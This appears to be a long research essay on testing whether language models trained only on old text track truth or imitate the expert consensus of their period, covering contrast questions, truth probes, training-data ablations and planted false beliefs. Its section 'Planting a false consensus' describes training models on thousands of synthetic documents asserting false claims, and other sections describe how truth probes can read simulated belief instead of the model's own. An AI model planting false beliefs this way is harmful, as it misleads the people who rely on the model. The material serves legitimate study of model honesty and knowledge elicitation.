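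Deduction couldn't produce the theory either, because it only draws out the consequences of existing premises. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed *abduction*, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall as they do on Earth. In Zahavy's view, this step depended on simulating physical experience, which language models can't do.

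The part about data is strong, but it ignores a small error. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. The planet travels about 538 million arcseconds in that time, so the discrepancy is roughly one part in 12.5 million. Correcting it would barely improve the score of a system trained to reduce its average error. But the discrepancy was far larger than the uncertainty in the observations, and astronomers had searched for half a century without finding Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain it. A model that tracks truth should give weight to an error that is small but certain. Even so, the case against Newton was inconclusive, because in 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger explained the shift by dust near the Sun, and many astronomers found this plausible.

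*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies that question whether the step from evidence to theory requires physical experience. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. But Feynman started from quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1911, so his route doesn't show that the theory was recoverable then. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a diagram can be enough to reveal this. Einstein's step may have been like this, because he recognised that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on are the same quantity.

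Balani and Panda's own example is Planck, who proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts without having to imagine falling. They argue that he had no data to generalise from, and that classical theory forced him to the idea by predicting infinite energy at high frequencies. They are right that he didn't need a body, but historians give a different account of his motives. In October 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had new measurements of infrared radiation that contradicted the accepted formula. Planck quickly found a formula that fitted them, and two months later he introduced fixed amounts of energy to justify it. The prediction of infinite energy seems to have played little part in his thinking. Of the two discoveries, Planck's is the better model for a contrast question, because published measurements pointed towards it.

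If Zahavy is right about gravity, the data available in 1911 best supported Newton's theory. A model that tracks truth would then fail the Hassabis test, as would one that simulates human beliefs.

### Doubting a theory without replacing it

A contrast question only requires the model to recognise that a belief is probably false, which is much easier than finding what should replace it. Zahavy grants that a current AI system could plausibly notice that a constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. He adds that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix."

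By 1907 Einstein was looking for a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity, but the theory he published in 1913 couldn't account for Mercury's orbit. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed another replacement in 1912, which was also wrong. In 1913 both men would have failed a test that required general relativity, even though they were right that Newton's theory needed replacing.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a related distinction from Zahavy's paper, between choosing among known explanations and coming up with one that nobody has put into words. Choosing among known explanations is ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the most plausible diagnosis from a list of diseases. Zahavy accepts that language models can do this but doubts that they can come up with the new explanations. A question that offers two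 answers requires only ordinary abduction, so a tester can accept his whole argument and still expect a model that tracks truth to do well.

Discovery tests also give strong evidence only if the model succeeds, and it will almost certainly fail. Suppose a truth-tracker would produce general relativity once in a thousand attempts and a simulator once in a million. A success would favour the tracker by 1,000 to 1, but a failure would favour the simulator by only 1.001 to 1. Asking whether a model doubts a mistaken belief is more informative when the model fails. With the success rates from the earlier invented example, one correct doubt favours the tracker by 6 to 1 and one failure favours the simulator by 2.25 to 1. The tester can also repeat the question for many beliefs.

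One objection is that doubting a theory is hard to separate from discovering a better one. Scientists rarely drop a successful theory until they have a replacement, and this is often sensible, because every theory has anomalies and most turn out to have ordinary explanations. When Uranus was straying from its predicted path in the 1840s, astronomers kept Newton's law, inferred that another planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later believed in Vulcan partly because of that success.

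Questions about Uranus and Mercury work well as a pair. If a model's answers cast doubt on Newton's law in both cases, they probably reflect a general bias against accepted views. If they support the law for Uranus but express some doubt about it for Mercury, given the failed searches for Vulcan, the model is distinguishing between similar anomalies on the evidence. The tester can also supply alternatives to Newton's law, as long as the correct one doesn't stand out. The American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity might weaken with distance very slightly faster than Newton thought, with an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2. His proposal would account for Mercury's anomaly but is wrong, which makes it a good distractor.

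Researchers have begun to test current models for something like doubt. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides Zahavy's jump into four steps and tests the first two. The researchers gave models incomplete data with an obvious default completion, then added constraints that excluded it. Several models abandoned the default and found a correct completion. In science nobody supplies a rule that excludes the favoured answer, so a model has to judge for itself whether the evidence is strong enough to abandon it.

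Balani and Panda cite a less encouraging result. As questions about causes got harder, the models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17%, but the spread of their output probabilities hardly changed. If period models behave the same way, their probabilities may be a poor guide to how well supported an answer is.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, asked in 2025 for tests of whether models can challenge what they learned in training. He suggested taking a recent discovery that the model shouldn't know about and checking whether the model starts to ask the right questions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* also avoids judging models only on whether they produce a finished theory. It splits the kind of reasoning that led from Kepler to Newton and Einstein into four steps and tests each one separately.

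### Period models still to be asked

Nobody appears to have published a test of talkie, Ranke-4B or TypewriterLM on a set of overturned scientific beliefs. The evaluations in *A Language Model from 1913*, for example, cover historical events and general ability.

A tester using talkie would first have to find out which period its answers represent. Its training text runs to the end of 1930, but when the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860 (Res Obscura, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*). One answer named James Buchanan as the American president and said Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Breen used the chat version and suspects that the etiquette manuals in its later training are partly responsible. If talkie gave an outdated answer about atoms, it might be repeating an expert view from 1860 that had already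 been corrected by 1930. The tester should therefore put a date in the question.

Ready-made lists of questions also need checking. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives instructions for producing 120 statements that are false but that Charles Darwin would have believed in about 1882. Half concern his own fields and half are general misconceptions. The researchers wanted them for modern models playing historical figures, but a period model could answer them too. The instructions exclude anything already known to be false in 1882, yet they give phlogiston, which chemists had abandoned by about 1800, as an example of what to include. They also mention the theory that bad air causes disease, which germ theory was already replacing.

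Light quanta look more promising for TypewriterLM, whose text ends in 1913. That year Planck and three colleagues recommended Einstein for the Prussian Academy of Sciences and excused his light quanta as a speculation that had perhaps missed the target. The consensus against light quanta was therefore firm, and Einstein, the main dissenter, had published in German. The tester could ask whether the maximum energy of electrons freed by light rises linearly with the light's frequency, as Einstein had predicted. The American physicist Robert Millikan expected to prove him wrong but had confirmed the prediction by 1916. TypewriterLM was trained on few scientific papers, so the question would have to include the measurements available in 1913 and the evidence that light is a wave.

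## Reading the answers and ruling out other explanations

Suppose TypewriterLM gets the question about electrons freed by light wrong, as most physicists of 1913 probably would have. A researcher can't tell why from the answer alone. The model may have weighed the evidence badly or not weighed it. It may also represent the right answer internally but predict that a book of 1913 would give the wrong one, because it was trained to predict books.

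### Answers, probabilities and probes

A model's stated answer is easy to collect, but it depends on the prompt and post-training as well as on what the model has inferred. It also doesn't show how close the decision was. If one model gives the truth a 45% chance and another gives it 1%, both may still be most likely to answer with the consensus.

Comparing the probabilities of rival answers, as Hla did with GPT-1900, reveals that difference. But the comparison can mislead when one answer has more possible forms than the other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how large this effect can be. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Suppose the error could take any of N forms. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training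 text would give the correct solution a probability of 1/2 and each incorrect form 1/(2N). The correct solution would win every head-to-head comparison, although the model had no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible incorrect ones together:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + Σ p(incorrectᵢ))

On this measure, a model with no preference scores 50%. His models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, or 77.6% when he counted only the incorrect solution that had appeared in training.

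The same thing could happen with contrast questions. A doctor in 1980 might have blamed an ulcer on stress, worry, excess acid or diet. If the tester compares "bacteria" with "stress" alone, the model will seem closer to the truth than it is. A better method is to list the wordings of each answer and add up their probabilities. The wordings should also be about the same length, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

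A *probe* avoids the wording of answers altogether. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers, h, and estimates whether the statement is true:

p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and w is a list of weights learned from statements labelled true or false. Researchers call w a truth direction.

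Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that the probes often worked on statements about other subjects. To check that the models used this information, they replaced some of the activations from the false statement that Chicago is in Canada with those from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. This pushed the model towards calling the false statement true. They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across such negated sentences, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63.

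A probe's reading can differ from the model's answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes on a small Llama model that read truth best from its middle layers. In later layers, the information was either lost or harder for a simple probe to read. So a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to distinguish true from false. A plausible guess is that the earlier layers infer the facts and the later ones adjust the answer to fit the supposed writer. In a period-restricted model, that adjustment could replace a correct inference with the answer a 1913 textbook would give.

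However, it isn't clear that these probes read truth. Informed people believe nearly every true statement in the probes' training data, so the labels fit "true" and "widely believed" equally well. Marks and Tegmark did not try to separate the two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that such probes probably capture the overlap between accepted human belief and fact. The labels fail to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for accepted belief, just as they fail to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

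### Few truth-like features, or many

Labels come from people, so one response is to train the probe without them. Collin Burns and colleagues did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turned each question into a pair of texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and had a probe assign each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. They then adjusted the probe to reduce

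loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 even though its probabilities add up to 1. The resulting probes classified answers slightly more accurately than the models did when asked directly, and they still worked when a prompt encouraged the model to answer falsely.

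But people's beliefs are mostly consistent too. Burns acknowledged in 2022 that the work didn't show how to separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that models at the time might represent only what a human would say.

Burns's plan for more capable models began with the hypothesis that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning internal features that follow the same logical rules as truth. Representing whether a statement is true, or whether a person would think so, often helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so rarely does. Researchers could look for one truth-like feature, then for another uncorrelated with it, until they had them all. If the model's own belief was among them, Burns expected that picking it out would take only one to three more bits of information, enough to choose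 among two to eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, might not be much harder.

Burns suggested getting one of these bits from questions that no human can answer. The "what a human would say" feature should then be close to 50%, while the model's own belief might be far from 50%. Contrast questions should separate the two more sharply, because the experts were confident and wrong. The human feature would strongly favor the experts' answer, while the model's own belief would favor the correct one if the truth was recoverable. With 1,024 candidates, the tester would need at least ten questions that each halved the remaining candidates, and more in practice because real features are noisy.

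Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed both the method and the idea that the list is short. They proved that a probe can reach zero loss, the lowest possible, without tracking truth. It can do so using any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property and doing the reverse when it doesn't.

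The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which ones training finds. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the unsupervised probes stopped detecting whether the reviews were positive, and many sorted them by the added word instead. In the next experiment, which is closer to a period consensus, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews whom everybody copies and gave her a randomly assigned opinion of each one. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might have done this just by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

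That explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question being tested. It showed her sorting texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, although they did well on other topics.

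Farquhar and colleagues think models represent many truth-like features, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people all help to predict internet text. The same argument applies to old books. A model trained on text up to 1913 would benefit from representing what physicists, clergymen and spiritualists each believed. Neither side has counted these features, but the argument makes it risky to assume there are only two.

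Later work has done more to improve the probes than to solve this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusts the activations to remove distractions such as the random words, but it doesn't claim to distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found truth directions that ranged from general to specific. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about the world, usually worked on the others. But they barely beat chance at detecting when a model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics (AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing deference to experts.

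Training on every kind of data together produced a probe that did well on all of them. So a general direction exists, but training on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues extracted several general directions at right angles to one another, each predicting truth across all the data. That counts somewhat against a short list, although the directions could be redundant copies of the same information. Ying and colleagues also found that moving the activations along a general direction slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers. A model may represent truth in a way that a probe can detect but that doesn't determine its answers.

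### Train on settled questions, test on contrast questions

A tester can use these probes without knowing in advance what they read. The tester first trains a probe on questions that were settled before the model's cutoff and whose accepted answers are still considered true. The true answer and the consensus answer are the same for all of these questions, so the probe may learn to read either truth or consensus. The tester then applies the probe to contrast questions, where the two answers differ, and checks which one the probe's output matches.

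For a model with a cutoff in the middle 1980s, the training statements might say that insulin lowers blood sugar or that it raises it. The test statements might say that clearing bacteria from the stomach keeps most duodenal ulcers from coming back, or that it makes no difference. Together with the model's stated answers, the results could fall into four patterns:

| Stated answer | Probe sides with | What might explain it |
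| --- | --- | --- |
| Period consensus | Truth | The model represents the truth but predicts what experts would say |
| Period consensus | Period consensus | The model hasn't inferred the truth, or the probe reads expert opinion |
| Truth | Truth | The model inferred the truth, copied a dissenter or read later text |
| Truth | Period consensus | The prompt or post-training changed the answer, or the probe reads expert opinion |

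The first pattern would be the most interesting, because the stated answers alone would have made the model look like a simulator. We would learn little from the second. The tester can make it somewhat more informative by adding training statements that the public of the period believed but experts knew to be false, since a probe that reads popular opinion would get these wrong. But a probe that reads expert opinion would still fit every label, as the better-informed simulators did in the vault.

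A more basic problem is that contrast questions require inference, where probes are least reliable. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four small models, on tasks from naming a city's country to arithmetic with three operations. In the model they examined most closely, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect by the fourth of 32 layers. But until about the tenth layer, it classified statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic statements only in later layers. They worked best on recalled facts and broke down when the model had to work out and store intermediate results.

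Before trusting a probe on ulcers, the tester should check it on settled questions that also take several steps of reasoning. They should compare many layers and choose among them before looking at any contrast question. Otherwise they could keep trying layers until the results from one happened to match modern medicine.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, so today's period models may be too weak to have one. Ying and colleagues' ordinary probes detected agreement with users better before post-training than after, with an AUC of 0.74 against about 0.6 in two Llama models. This is one more reason to test a period model before training it to chat.

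### Separating judgment from contrariness

Whether the tester uses answers or probes, they need the model's scores on both overturned and surviving beliefs to rule out a contrarian. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint sights and sounds, combines the two scores. Let H be the share of overturned beliefs that the model rejects, its hits, and F the share of surviving beliefs that it rejects, its false alarms. The model's sensitivity is

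d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Some invented results show how the measure behaves:

| Model | Overturned beliefs rejected | Surviving beliefs rejected | Sensitivity, d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly contrarian | 60% | 55% | 0.13 |
| Discerning | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
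| Discerning but cautious | 21% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Extreme contrarian | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Human-belief simulator | 10% | 10% | 0 |

A contrarian gains nothing by objecting more often, because its false alarms rise along with its hits. Subtracting one percentage from the other isn't enough, as the third row shows. The cautious model separates the two groups as well as the second model does, but it needs stronger grounds to object, so its percentages differ by only 20 points, compared with 50 for the second model. Treating the two models as equally good assumes that a model's doubts about each group follow bell curves with the same spread, which may be only roughly true.

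Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. With 20 beliefs in each group, a d′ of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.5, which still excludes zero. Rejection rates of 60% and 55% give a d′ of about 0.13, but in groups of 20 they differ by only one belief, 12 rejected versus 11. The tester would need about 750 beliefs in each group to distinguish a true d′ of 0.13 from zero.

A tester who has probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can calculate the AUC without deciding how much doubt counts as rejection. The AUC here is the chance that the model doubts a randomly chosen overturned belief more than a randomly chosen surviving one. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86, and a d′ of 0.13 to about 0.54.

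High sensitivity (d′) still doesn't show how the model separated the overturned beliefs from the surviving ones. If the challengers of the overturned beliefs wrote more or better, the model could get a high d′ by repeating the dissenters it had read most about. Matching the two groups by how prominent their challengers were reduces this risk, but changing what the model reads is a more direct check.

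### Removing the dissenters, then the evidence

Imagine that a model trained on text up to 1950 says that the continents have moved. It may have weighed the fossils and rock formations, or it may be repeating Wegener and du Toit. To find out, the tester trains the same model again without the dissenters' writings, and then again without the evidence:

| Training text | A model that copies dissenters | A model that weighs the evidence |
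| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything up to 1950 | Accepts drift | Accepts drift |
| Without the dissenters | Rejects drift | Accepts drift |
| Without the evidence | Accepts drift | Rejects drift |
| Without either | Rejects drift | Rejects drift |

A real model will probably do some of both, so tracking the probability it gives to drift is better than waiting for its answer to change. Suppose the probability is 60% with everything included, 52% without the dissenters and 20% without the evidence. Most of the model's support for drift would then depend on the evidence. The tester should also remove an equal amount of unrelated geology in another run, because removing any text can make a model perform worse. Each version needs several runs with different random starting values, since two runs on the same text can differ.

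Talkie and its modern twin are a precedent for comparing models that differ only in their training text. The difficult part is deciding what to cut from the training text. Deleting Wegener's and du Toit's books would leave hundreds of summaries by their critics. If the tester also deleted the critics' papers, the arguments for the consensus would disappear. Cutting individual passages would be better, perhaps with another language model to find them and people to check a sample.

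Keeping the evidence is easier than removing it. A tester can leave a report on *Mesosaurus* fossils in Brazil in the corpus while taking out Wegener's book. But such reports are scattered across thousands of documents, and no tester could remove every map that shows how the coasts match. Removing reports of the fossils and the marks of ancient ice would be more practical. If a model weighs evidence, this should lower the probability it assigns to continental drift, though not to zero.

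Removing the dissenters' writing from the training data may also remove their idea. A model that never read about continental drift might not think of it, even if it could weigh the evidence for it well. The question should therefore state both possibilities, so the model only has to choose between them.

Cost limits how well anyone can do this. Willison estimates that training a model to match GPT-2 costs $73, so five versions with four runs each would cost about $1,500. But a model of that size probably can't weigh geological evidence, and twenty runs of a model that might be able to would cost far more.

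### Planting a false consensus

Testers can avoid much of this editing by inventing the false belief. They write documents in which experts agree on something untrue, train a model on them, and test how the model treats the claim. They don't have to reconstruct what was known in 1950, because they decided what the documents contain.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply models come to hold such planted beliefs. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. One claim between these extremes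 was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

For most of the planted beliefs, the models did much more than repeat what they had been taught. A model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven. Models usually kept the false belief when the researchers warned them that their training had included something false and told them to reason from first principles. They also kept it through four rounds of debate with another model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, thinking for longer made little difference.

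Planted beliefs in obvious falsehoods were less stable. The model trained on an altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. More generally, planted beliefs took hold more firmly when the original model had given the false claim a higher probability. A model that weighs new testimony against what it has already learned would show this pattern. But the claims given a low probability probably also contradicted more of the earlier training text, so the model may just have been following the larger amount of text.

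The experiment also suggests that a truth probe may detect what a model is currently assuming instead of what it would conclude on reflection. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary one on general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, it usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. The results were similar when the model hadn't been retrained and had only a prompt asserting the claim, even though the prompted model often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise it. If a prompt tells a period model to answer as a physicist of 1900, the probe could well classify that physicist's beliefs as true.

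A stricter probe did better. The researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained a probe to tell true from false using these claims and 20 ordinary facts. They always tested the probe on a claim left out of its training. It detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference needn't mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text. The 20 planted true claims helped control for this, and a tester who plants a false consensus should also plant some true claims.

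The main gap in this experiment as a test of truth versus consensus is that every planted document supported the false claim. The only evidence against the claim was what the model had learned earlier. A model that tracked truth could reasonably accept a plausible claim after thousands of documents supported it and none contradicted it.

Krestnikov's experiments put the true and false answers in the same training text. In some of his corpora the errors were random, and in others the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule. His 86-million-parameter models preferred correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when they followed the false rule. In that case, the correct solution's share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were the same length. Models with up to about 3 billion parameters also showed no preference. When incorrect solutions outnumbered correct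 ones, the models preferred the incorrect ones. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

A mistaken scientific consensus resembles the consistent false rule more than random errors, because its textbooks agree with one another. These results suggest that training on text doesn't by itself favour the truth over a consistent mistake. But one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, lost to the correct answer, and Krestnikov can't explain why. He has also withdrawn the claim in his first version that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, after finding that his earlier measure had produced much of the effect.

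More importantly, no measurement in these corpora conflicts with the false rule, whereas some measurements did conflict with period consensuses, at least where the truth was recoverable. Krestnikov did try adding verification to the problems, which increased the models' preference for the correct answer. He measured this only with the older head-to-head comparison, so it needs repeating with the stricter one.

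A fuller test would supply both the evidence and the consensus. In an invented world, for example, 500 treatises could give the wrong melting point for a metal, all relying on one early experiment. Ten independent laboratory notebooks record measurements, each with a 70% chance of favouring the true value over the accepted one. If seven favour the true value and three the accepted one, the notebooks support the true value by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The 500 treatises add little because they share a single source. A model that tracks truth should give the value the notebooks favour, provided the text makes clear where the treatises got their figure.

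The tester could then add another 500 treatises that repeat the accepted value without any new measurements and retrain the model. A human-belief simulator should become more confident in the accepted value, while a truth-tracker's answer should hardly change.
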